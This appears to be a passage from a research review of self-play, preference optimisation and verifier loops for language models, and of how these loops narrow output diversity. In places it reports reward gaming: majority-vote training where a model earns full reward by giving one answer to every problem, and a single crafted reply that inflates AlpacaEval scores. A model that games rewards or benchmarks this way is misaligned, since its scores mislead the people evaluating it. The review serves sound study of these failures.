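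Low temperature also complicates the SPIN results. The standard evaluation software picks the most probable token at each step on GSM8k and compares the probabilities of fixed answer options on the other five leaderboard tests. None of these scores measures the average quality of responses sampled at temperature 1, which is what the ceiling limits. A model that matched ChatGPT's distribution perfectly could therefore score higher on GSM8k than ChatGPT's sampled answers do, without contradicting SPIN's theorem. SFT models get the same benefit, so the higher score would not be evidence for self-play.

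### Learning from a handful of demonstrations

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (2024) makes the bolder claim that its method, DITTO, can take a model beyond its demonstrations. DITTO adapts a model to one person's preferences using only a few examples. Like SPIN, it treats the demonstrations as better than the model's responses, but it also ranks responses from later versions of the model above those from earlier versions. The argument for DITTO resembles the one for D-REX, which also extrapolates from an automatic ranking.

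In a user study, participants wrote demonstrations for tasks such as emailing an adviser to ask for feedback. They then compared the outputs of several methods on new tasks. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons and SFT won 55.5%. Prompting a model with the demonstrations won 51.6%, and prompts that participants wrote and refined themselves won 46.9%. A model with neither demonstrations nor a custom prompt won 27.3%.

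DITTO outperforms SFT much more clearly than SPIN does in the later benchmark comparisons. However, the tasks were different, and SFT has little to learn from when there are only a few examples. The DITTO study also measured participants' own preferences, which a school mathematics test cannot measure.

However, these win rates compare the methods with one another, not with the participants' own writing. They support the claim that DITTO learns more than SFT from the same demonstrations, but they do not show whether DITTO's emails surpass the demonstrations. To test that, participants would need to write their own emails for the new tasks and choose between those and DITTO's without knowing which was which.

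## Experiments with a judge or a verifier

When a judge or verifier picks the winner, whether a model improves on its demonstrations depends on how reliable the verdicts are. In Go, the verdicts are always correct.

### Go without human games

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search algorithm. For a given position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win. The search explores how the game might continue and usually finds a better move than the network would alone. As the program plays itself, training adjusts the network to predict the moves the search chose and the eventual winner, which makes the next search stronger.

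DeepMind compared AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, with a network of the same design trained on human games. It reported that AlphaGo Zero beat the human-trained player within the first 24 hours of training, although the human-trained network was still better at predicting professional players' moves. After 40 days, AlphaGo Zero also surpassed Master, the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 victory over the version that beat Lee Sedol is a less controlled test of self-play, because Silver and Hassabis list other differences between the two, including AlphaGo Zero's use of one network instead of two and its lack of hand-engineered input features.

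Self-play for chatbots usually has neither advantage. No search improves on the model's first answer, and a judge can only estimate which answer is better because that is a matter of opinion.

### A small judge

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on two chat models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The judge was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. They split about 60,000 prompts evenly across three rounds. The model generated five responses to each prompt and was trained on the ones PairRM scored highest and lowest.

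The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Because such judges tend to favour long answers, the test also gives a length-controlled win rate, which is statistically corrected for length. Over three rounds, this rate rose from 17.11% to 28.53% for Mistral and from 22.92% to 38.77% for Llama. Mistral's gains shrank from 7.7 points in the first round to 1.6 in the third, but both models were still improving. With repeated DPO using the same judge, the rate peaked at 24.23% in the second round, then fell to 22.30%.

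Results on other tests were less favourable. Mistral's average on the Open LLM Leaderboard peaked at 66.75 in the second round and fell to 66.40 in the third, while its GSM8k score dropped from 44.35 to 42.68. Wu and colleagues suggest that training on preferences may weaken other abilities.

These runs also differ from the exact updates in the theory. Wu and colleagues set the step size η to 1,000. If one response has a win rate 0.1 above another's, an exact update would raise its log-odds relative to the other by 100, so the model would give its best-rated response almost every time. As with SPIN at λ = 0.1, the gradual improvement must come from solving each round only partly.

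PairRM can also improve a model without training, by picking the best of 16 responses. This raised the original Mistral's length-controlled win rate to 22.45%, still well below the trained model's 28.53% with a single response. After training, picking from 16 responses added another 3.6 points. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had not learned to exploit PairRM's errors. The gain shows that PairRM's choices still agreed with GPT-4's, but both judges could favor the same style.

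### Confident verdicts on near-identical answers

S-SPPO, the 2026 successor to SPPO, keeps the same models, judge and number of rounds. With GPT-4 Turbo as the annotator, its final Llama model wins 52.19% of AlpacaEval comparisons, or 47.46% with length control, while SPPO's final model scores 46.84% and 44.79%. With the GPT-4 annotator that Wu and colleagues used, S-SPPO's scores drop to 46.52% and 40.95%. Changing the annotator moves SPPO's length-controlled score by 6 points, more than twice S-SPPO's lead over it.

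S-SPPO aims to correct PairRM's confident preferences between answers that mean nearly the same thing. If S is the similarity of two responses, from 0 to 1, and ŵ is the estimated win rate, the corrected target is

1/2 + (1 − S)(ŵ − 1/2)

With a similarity of 0.9, a win rate of 0.95 becomes 0.545, which cuts the target change in the winner's log-probability from 450 to 45 at η = 1,000. The method also adds a term that pushes the model's internal representations of the two responses apart. Correcting the targets alone raised the length-controlled win rate from 44.79% to 46.16%, about half the total gain, so overconfident verdicts are probably only part of the problem.

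Chen and colleagues say that SPPO shows a "severe performance collapse" on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user queries. The Llama model's score fell from 31.0 after the first round of SPPO to 29.8 after the third, while with S-SPPO it rose from 30.0 to 31.5. But with 500 queries, each score has a sampling error of about 2 points. SPPO's conversation score on MT-Bench also fell, from 8.01 to 7.93. These small declines suggest that SPPO had stopped improving on those tests, but they are weak evidence of collapse.

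A more accurate judge need not produce a better model either. Huang and colleagues trained models with judges built on Gemma-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Their best Gemma judge picked the right answer 57.6% of the time on a standard test, and their best Llama judge 71.0%. Yet the models trained with Gemma judges reached 46.8 on Arena-Hard, while those trained with Llama judges peaked at 45.5, in the second of three rounds. The judges' test may have measured skills that mattered little for these queries, or the models may not have been able to use the more accurate verdicts.

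### Letting the student beat the teacher

Tsai and colleagues' 2026 study of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) offers the closest comparison between fixed winners and judged winners. GPT-4o wrote a demonstration answer for every prompt, then rated it alongside five responses from the model in training. Either GPT-4o's answer or one of the model's responses could win if their ratings differed enough.

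Tsai and colleagues also tried a rule like SPIN's, under which GPT-4o's answer always won. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after three rounds, with GPT-4o as both the opponent and the evaluation judge.

| Which answers can win | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either side's, by rating | 43.90% | 41.77% | 5,324 |
| Only GPT-4o's, when rated higher | 37.98% | 38.62% | 4,802 |
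| GPT-4o's, always | 35.17% | 41.99% | 3,207 |
| The model's own, with no GPT-4o answers | 36.97% | 40.91% | 2,648 |
| No training | 31.71% | 35.51% | 2,237 |

Letting the model's own answers win raised the length-controlled win rate by almost 9 points but did not raise the raw win rate. The advantage therefore depends on a statistical correction applied to unusually long answers, and Tsai and colleagues had not checked whether the correction works at such lengths. Removing the demonstrations lowered the length-controlled win rate by 7 points, so the judge worked best when it had good examples to compare with the model's answers.

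In the main run, the length-controlled win rate rose from 31.71% to 39.01%, then 41.57%, then 45.32%. GPT-4o initially gave its own answers an average of 4.86 out of 6 and the model's 3.28. By the second round the averages were almost equal, and by the third the model's was 0.26 higher. On AlpacaEval, the final model won 388 comparisons with GPT-4o, lost 416 and tied one. This comparison directly tests whether the model's answers are better than the average demonstration, which is the second sense of exceeding the demonstrations. By GPT-4o's judgments, the small model roughly matched its teacher on chat prompts but did not surpass it.

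GPT-4o's evaluation is hard to trust here because GPT-4o was also the teacher, the training judge and the opponent. Tsai and colleagues cite 2026 research showing that a judge favours models trained on its own output. They also cite 2025 work showing that giving the same crafted reply to every prompt can score 86.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval. That reply is useless to users, so a high score alone doesn't establish quality.

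How long the models kept improving depended on the judge and the opponent. With Llama-3.1-70B as the training judge, the small Llama's win rate rose to 40.01% in the second round and only to 40.13% in the third. Mistral-7B peaked in the first round when trained with Mistral Large as the judge. When GPT-4o was the judge, Mistral's win rate against GPT-4o kept rising, from 6.77% to 18.44%, but its win rate against an older GPT-4 stopped rising after the second round. Its answers meanwhile grew from 1,375 to 7,506 characters.

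DNO also reuses some pairs from earlier rounds. Without them, the length-controlled win rate was 35.00%, compared with 44.92% in a matched run that kept them. A model that is no longer trained against its old mistakes may start making them again, although Tsai and colleagues did not check for particular mistakes. They ran each configuration only once, and two runs of the full method produced answers averaging 3,786 and 5,324 characters, so small differences between rows in the table may be due to chance.

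### The model as its own judge

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) uses the model being trained as the judge. Its starting model, Llama 2 70B, learned from 3,200 human demonstrations and 1,630 examples of how to score answers. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored them out of five. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair for DPO.

The model's raw AlpacaEval win rate rose from 9.94% after the initial fine-tuning to 15.38% after one round of training on its own scores and 20.44% after a second. Its average answer length also grew, from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. The scoring instructions may have encouraged longer answers, since an answer had to be comprehensive to earn the fourth point. The researchers also preferred the later models in a blind comparison on 50 prompts, but people may rate detailed answers higher, as the judge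 does.

Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little, and the GSM8k score fell from 60.27 to 57.70 over the two rounds. Scores for writing, role-play and the humanities rose. The paper concludes that the training mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows. The model also became a slightly better judge, and its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7% to 81.7% even though it received no new examples of scoring.

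With length controlled, the gains lasted longer but still slowed. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran this method for four rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and compared it with a version that also trains the model's judgments on its own ratings of them. The table compares these runs with SPPO by length-controlled win rate. All three started from the same model but used different prompts.

| Method | Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
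|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | PairRM | 22.92% | 31.73% | 35.15% | 38.77% | – |
| Self-rewarding with length control | The model | 22.92% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Meta-rewarding | The model | 22.92% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |

Self-rewarding gained 0.6 points in its fourth round, while meta-rewarding gained 4. The average answer stayed near 2,000 characters in all three runs, so the gains did not come from much longer answers. The difference between the last two rows suggests that a judge that does not improve can limit the model it trains.

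Some loops get worse sooner. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) scores responses by how much more probable DPO training has made them. The method's length-controlled win rate fell in the third round, as did that of a comparison method that used a language model as the judge. On a Llama-3-8B model, the comparison method lost between 2.6 and 4.9 points in that round, depending on the measure. The paper suggests that reusing the same prompts in every round may have contributed.

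A simple model shows how self-judging can help without any new information. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) uses the log-probability of a response as the model's score for it. If a KL penalty of weight β holds each round near the current model, the exact update is

p_{t+1}(y) ∝ p_t(y)^(1 + 1/β)

which is equivalent to lowering the sampling temperature. This example is the reference's own calculation. Suppose every question has one right and one wrong answer. On 80% of questions the model gives the right answer 60% of the time, and on the rest 40% of the time. With β = 2, each round multiplies the log-odds by 1.5. After five rounds, average accuracy rises from 56% to 77%, and with further rounds it approaches 80%. The model improves on the questions it usually gets right and gets worse on the others.

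Real self-judging can do better than this, because recognising a good answer may be easier than writing one. But if the model's judgments contain no information beyond its own probabilities, self-rewarding achieves no more than lowering the sampling temperature could.

### Rules and tests as judges

A verifier can supply information that the model lacks. verl's *Recipe* for SPIN, from the documentation of an open-source training library, uses a rule-based verifier to pick winners instead of always preferring the human demonstration, as SPIN does. In its example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct writes several solutions to each GSM8k problem, a rule ranks them, and the DPO loss raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. The documentation presents this as a way to exceed the quality of human data, but gives no benchmark results to show whether it works.

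Despite the name, this method is closer to preference training than to SPIN, because the preferred solutions come from the model itself. People still supply the problems and the correct final answers, but the model no longer has to imitate their reasoning. Training needs solutions of different quality, so the model learns nothing from a problem if its attempts all fail or all succeed. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, eight attempts will include a correct one only 8% of the time.

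In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model sets its own problems. Each problem consists of a short Python program, an input and the output that the program produces. The model hides one part and tries to recover it from the other two. Running the code shows whether the problem is valid and whether the solution is right. As problem-setter, the model gets no reward for problems that it always or never solves, and otherwise gets more reward for harder ones. This encourages it to set problems just within its reach, much as self-play in Go always provides an opponent of about equal strength.

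The training used no human-written problems or solutions, yet average scores on coding and mathematics tests rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 for one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. Gains in mathematics suggest that the models learned more than how to solve their own coding puzzles. But unlike AlphaGo Zero, all three had already learned from huge amounts of human text and code, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was new ability.

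### New ability or better odds

Researchers study this question with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of success within k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Training that only makes existing solutions more likely should raise pass@1 but not pass@k for large k, and may lower pass@k. In the two-answer example above, five rounds raise pass@1 from 56% to 77% but lower pass@10 from 99.9% to 87%. The trained model answers the difficult questions wrongly so consistently that extra attempts rarely help.

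Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with a verifier. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models caught up and often overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points with 128 attempts. Lucky guesses could inflate these scores, so the researchers also read some of the original models' reasoning and found valid solutions to most of the hard problems they checked.

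*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) came to the opposite conclusion after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks. Pass@1 rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 on logic puzzles. The trained model reached 100% on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. But pass@k improved little or fell on some mathematics tests that the starting model already handled well.

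The two sets of results are compatible. A short run on familiar problems mostly makes the model more reliable at finding solutions it already knew, while it can learn more from a long run on unfamiliar tasks. Even a pass@k of zero does not prove that the starting model could not produce a solution. If the solution's probability were one in 100,000 per attempt, the model would find it in 256 attempts only 0.3% of the time. A language model gives almost every string some probability, so in a formal sense all training only changes those probabilities.

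The important question in practice is whether training can lead a model to regularly produce solutions that nobody could have found by sampling it beforehand. On a single problem, a verifier can reward only what the model already produces. But success on easier problems can make solutions to harder ones more likely, and those solutions can then be rewarded too. AlphaGo Zero progressed this way from random moves, which would almost never have produced a champion's game.

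Language models have now clearly gone beyond what people had shown them. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, with the company's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain a computer proof checker and its library, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This does not show that self-play was the cause.

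### Training on majority votes

When no one knows the correct answer to a problem, a model's most common answer can stand in for it. The model attempts the problem many times, and training rewards the attempts that reach that answer. At first this can improve accuracy for the same reason that lowering the sampling temperature can.

In the two-answer example, accuracy would rise towards 80% and stay there, but in the experiments of *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* it eventually collapsed. The example treats each problem separately, whereas a real network can learn one strategy that earns reward on all of them. Because the reward measures only agreement among the model's answers, the model can maximize it by giving the same answer to every problem. A majority vote gives each of those answers full reward, even though a verifier would reject nearly all of them. The training reward can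 therefore keep rising while accuracy falls.

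## Experiments on diversity and minority behaviours

In the extreme case, a model gives the same answer to every problem, but its answers often start becoming less varied much earlier, while accuracy and win rates are still rising. How severe this loss of variety looks depends on how researchers measure it.

### What the measures pick up

| Measure | Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Divide the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of sequences | Whether different wordings express the same idea |
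| Embedding spread | Turn each response into a vector that represents its meaning, then average one minus the similarity over all pairs | The loss of a small group of responses |
| Entropy | Average −log p over the model's own output | Whether the variety lies in wording or in ideas |
| Coverage | Count how many known valid answers appear among N responses | How often each answer appears |
| Match to human answers | Compare the share of each answer with a survey or a record of what people did | Whether each answer appears in the right context |

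These measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared a base model with a version trained to reason before answering. On creative writing, the trained model used more varied wording (an adjusted n-gram score of 0.80, up from 0.23) but told more similar stories (an embedding spread of 0.20, down from 0.54). Entropy seems to follow variety in wording closely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between entropy and n-gram diversity during the training of a Llama model.

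Embedding spread changes little when a minority behaviour disappears. Suppose two responses have an average similarity of 0.85 if they express the same idea and 0.70 if they express different ideas. If 95% of responses express one idea and 5% another, the average similarity is 0.836. Eliminating the 5% group raises it only to 0.85.

Coverage has the opposite weakness because it counts rare and common answers equally. According to the LessWrong post *training language models for controlled stochasticity*, Qwen3 names Wednesday about 80% of the time when asked for a random weekday. A hundred answers would probably still include every weekday.

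### Diversity over repeated rounds

In the main experiments on SPIN, SPPO and self-rewarding training, each round was evaluated mostly by benchmark scores and win rates. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, measured diversity directly in related loops that used a verifier. They first fine-tuned models on correct solutions to four sets of problems. In each later round, the model wrote 50 answers per problem, and the verifier marked each one right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. One loop used SFT on the right answers, another used DPO on pairs of right and wrong answers, and a third alternated between the two.

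Accuracy generally rose, then levelled off or dipped after four or five rounds. On GSM8k, Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% to a best score of 68.9% with repeated SFT, 71.0% with repeated DPO and 72.8% with alternating the two. Over the same rounds, its distinct n-grams, embedding spread and share of distinct equations all fell, among both correct and incorrect answers.

Wu and colleagues also tested the GSM8k-trained models on a separate set of algebra problems. Models trained with the two loops that included SFT got worse at these as training went on. Repeated DPO raised overall accuracy but widened the gap between the easiest and hardest problems.

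The loss of diversity among right answers contradicts the idealised theory of selection loops. A verifier gives every right answer the same reward, so they should keep their relative frequencies. But Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.75, which creates the same steady bias towards common answers as recursive training without selection. If a single token decides between two equally valid approaches, and the model fits its samples exactly in every round, the share of an approach that starts at 10% would fall to 5.1%, then 2.0%, then 0.5%.

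Diversity can also fall before accuracy does. In *Multiagent Finetuning*, Subramaniam, Du and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained a single model on answers that agreed with a majority vote. Its accuracy on competition mathematics stopped improving after one round and then declined, while its responses became much more alike.

*R-Diverse* (2026) describes a similar decline in R-Zero, a self-play method in which a model learns from mathematical problems it generates. The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model fell from 49.1 after the third round to 42.9 after the fifth. With a modified method that penalises recycled problems and problems that exercise the same skill in different words, the score kept improving for all five rounds and reached 52.6. This is good evidence that repetition contributed to R-Zero's decline.

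### A single pass of alignment

Most measurements of diversity come from models that went through each stage of alignment once. Karouzos and colleagues studied 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They sampled 16 responses to each prompt on 15 tasks and measured the spread of the responses' embeddings after every stage. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's diversity.

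| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7% | 93% |

Most of Think's loss of diversity came from SFT, which in theory should reproduce the diversity of its demonstrations. SFT probably reduced diversity because the demonstrations were narrow, since only two teacher models wrote them. Instruct started from Think's SFT model and trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity. The new data also differed in other ways, so the number of sources may not explain all of the recovery.

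*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) supports the theory more directly. In its experiments, some models started out too uniform and others too varied, and SFT could move both kinds towards the target diversity. This also helps reconcile the Olmo results with Liu's finding, cited in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), that SFT preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40–79% of the TruthfulQA questions in Liu's tests drew responses that all had the same meaning.

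Some narrowing is desirable because it removes mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues repeated their measurements using only correct responses. On an instruction-following test, 83% of the decline in diversity remained. On one programming test, less than 10% remained, so nearly all the variety lost there was errors.

*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) separates the two effects differently, by calculating the highest entropy a model could have at its accuracy. For example, if one of ten moves is right and a model picks it 60% of the time, its entropy can be as high as 1.55, with the errors spread evenly. If the errors are all the same wrong move, the entropy is 0.67. When researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to play games, entropy fell in the first few passes over the data by much more than the gain in accuracy made necessary.

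This lost variety limits majority voting, one way a model can exceed its demonstrators. On GSM8k, taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the Olmo base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, because Think's answers were nearly all the same. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it also had less to gain. On TruthfulQA, where the most common answer is often a popular misconception, voting lowered every model's accuracy.

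### Different models, similar answers

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for convergence both within and between models. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to a prompt was above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success.

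Measured against a suitable baseline, the convergence is real but smaller than these figures suggest. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead used a baseline of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same prompt, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of Jiang and colleagues' pairs under a sampling method intended to increase diversity.

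Schaeffer and colleagues also sorted 750 metaphors about time from 15 models by what they compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and there were many rarer images, such as a pickpocket, a glacier and a candle. But the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, so without human answers to the same prompts, we cannot tell whether the models exaggerate people's habits or reproduce them.

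### Raters' taste for typical text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to the people who rate responses. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal ratings for correctness and compared their ratings for helpfulness. Raters tended to prefer the response to which a base model gave a higher probability. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the reward as

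r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log p_ref(y | x)

where r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias towards typical text. Preference training with a KL weight of β then leads to

p*(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x, y)/β)

Among equally good responses, this works like a lower sampling temperature. A larger KL weight weakens the effect but does not remove it.

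If each round uses the previous model as its reference and the raters' taste stays fixed, the formula's exponent after t exact rounds is 1 + tα/β. With α/β = 0.5, a response that starts at 10% falls to 3.6% after one round, 1.2% after two and 0.14% after four, even though raters consider it as good as the alternative.

If the model judges its own outputs, its preferences could change too. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) found that post-training made a model's writing more predictable but barely increased its preference for predictable writing when judging. This suggests that self-judging doesn't necessarily strengthen the bias every round, although even a constant bias accumulates.

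Zhang and colleagues estimate α at 0.57 for one base model and 0.65 for another. These estimates come from log-probabilities per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, so they must be converted first. For a 200-token response, 0.57 becomes about 0.003, which gives an exponent of only 1.03 at β = 0.1. The evidence that the bias exists is strong, but its effect in training may be much smaller than the unconverted estimates would imply.

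Raters' taste also can't directly explain narrowing that occurs before preference training. Zhang and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter Tulu model on poems and found that embedding spread fell from 45.4% in the base model to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. About 70% of the decline therefore came before preference training.

### Recovering variety by prompting

The trained model can still produce much of the lost variety. In verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues propose as a remedy, the user prompts the model for several responses and their probabilities. With this prompt, the Tulu model's diversity after DPO was about 30%, or two thirds of the base model's. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that prompting or sampling alone cannot solve the problem, but the only such change they tested was to stop the model from reasoning before it answers.

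Asking for several answers at once probably increases diversity more than asking for probabilities does. On a four-point scale, human raters scored the diversity of jokes at 1.83 with an ordinary prompt, 2.93 when the prompt asked for a list and 3.01 when it also asked for probabilities. For poems, the probabilities helped more, and the scores for the same three prompts were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tested coverage by having GPT-4o give up to 100 answers to each of a set of simple questions. A plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% of the known ones, while the original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6%.

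Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler wording changes, such as telling the model that it was a poet who avoided clichés. Embedding diversity rose sharply. Among the responses they could classify, the share expressing the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the increase in the number of distinct ideas was too small to distinguish from chance.

Prompting can also bring a model closer to human behaviour. Zhang and colleagues had models play the potential donor in conversations about a charity and compared the simulated donations with real ones. When prompted with verbalized sampling, GPT-4.1 matched the distribution of real donations about as well as a smaller model trained on the human conversations.

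### Following a minority

A fall in overall diversity does not show whose answers disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues found that some of Think's largest losses of diversity were on questions that invite different perspectives. Its embedding spread fell by 78% on PRISM, a collection of conversations on topics that include values and controversial issues. Yet its responses still contradicted one another more often than they agreed. Several opinions may have survived, or the model may have been incoherent, and the measures cannot distinguish the two.

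Some evidence suggests that preference training harms minorities. Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chakraborty and colleagues in which training on a single reward amplified majority preferences until they dominated almost completely, as the theory of preference collapse predicts. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments per example and found that reward models and language-model judges matched human ratings less well when people disagreed about responses of similar overall quality, which is where minorities matter most.

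None of these studies follows an identified minority opinion, dialect or style through rounds of self-play. The work on selection loops comes closer. Falahati and colleagues prove that when two rewards are each used for some of the selections, the outputs that score highest under each reward can both survive, in proportions close to each reward's share of the selections. When the selections were split unevenly in their image experiment, less variety survived than this result predicts, but selecting between image classes is a poor substitute for training a language model on people's disagreements.

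A direct test would use a behaviour whose share of the demonstrations differs from the share of judges who prefer it. Suppose 10% of demonstrations show behaviour B, the rest show A, and 40% of judges consistently prefer B. Responses showing A and B should be equally accurate and similar in length, so that B does not lose for an unrelated reason. The predicted outcomes under exact updates are then very different.

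| Training loop | Predicted share of B at rest |
|---|---|
| SPIN, if it converges | 10% |
| Self-play with the judges, no KL penalty | 0% |
| The same, with a fixed reference at 10% B and τ = 0.1 | 3.9% |
| SFT on picks from four options | 32% |

Researchers would sample new prompts at a temperature of 1 after every round and classify the responses. With 2,000 independent responses, the standard error for a 10% share is about 0.7 percentage points. They would also need a control trained with SFT on the same demonstrations, and enough rounds to see whether B's share had settled. If B disappeared from ordinary responses, they would ask for several different answers to see whether the model could still produce it. They would also repeat the test with prompts that reveal the user's group, to see whether the model had learned to serve both groups or only the majority.

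### Testing the remedies

Subramaniam and colleagues preserved variety by training several copies of one model on different data. The copies answered a problem, debated it and took a majority vote. Each copy that wrote initial answers then trained only on its own initial answers that matched the vote, while other copies learned to criticise and revise answers. On competition mathematics, Phi-3's accuracy rose from 58.8% after the first round to 66.0% after the fifth, and Mistral's from 22.5% to 28.2%, with standard errors of about 2 points in the first round.

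Embedding spread stayed roughly level over these rounds, and each copy assigned lower and lower probability to the others' responses. Those probabilities could also fall if each copy's responses became narrower in a different way. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that voting works better when the voting models differ, but it does not show that any single model stayed diverse. Running several models also takes more compute.

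An entropy bonus rewards variety during training. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that such a bonus raises the probability of rare responses relative to common ones when their rewards are equal. When this result is combined with Zhang and colleagues' formula, a bonus of weight h changes the exponent on p_ref to (β + α)/(β + h), so equally good responses keep their original proportions when h equals α. A smaller bonus leaves some concentration, while a larger one makes rare responses more common than they were. The bonus also weakens the preference for better responses, which reduces quality.

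*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) changes how the winning response is chosen, picking the most unusual one above a minimum reward. If "unusual" means rare, this rule should protect minority responses from the judge's slight preferences, but it would push a view held by 10% of people towards an equal share rather than keep it at 10%.

S-SPPO's repulsion term is a less direct remedy. Chen and colleagues intend it to keep the model's internal representations of winning and losing responses from collapsing together, but a model could keep these representations far apart and still produce only one of the responses.

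Karouzos and colleagues suggest removing the KL penalty as a remedy for diversity loss, and RL-Zero kept 93% of its diversity without one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Think and Instruct also had no KL penalty during reinforcement learning. RL-Zero differed from them by skipping SFT and DPO, and it was much less accurate, at 50% to 61% on GSM8k against 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. The comparison therefore does not contradict the prediction that a stronger penalty keeps a model closer to its reference. Testing that prediction would require runs that differ only in the penalty.

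Retaining old data is better supported by theory than by published tests on language models. *DIVE* (2025) argues that losses of diversity build up over rounds of preference training, and it draws on responses from every round so far. This resembles accumulating data in recursive training. Human demonstrations should also be able to restore a lost behaviour if they still contain it. The finding that SFT moves diversity towards its target, whether it starts above or below, supports this.
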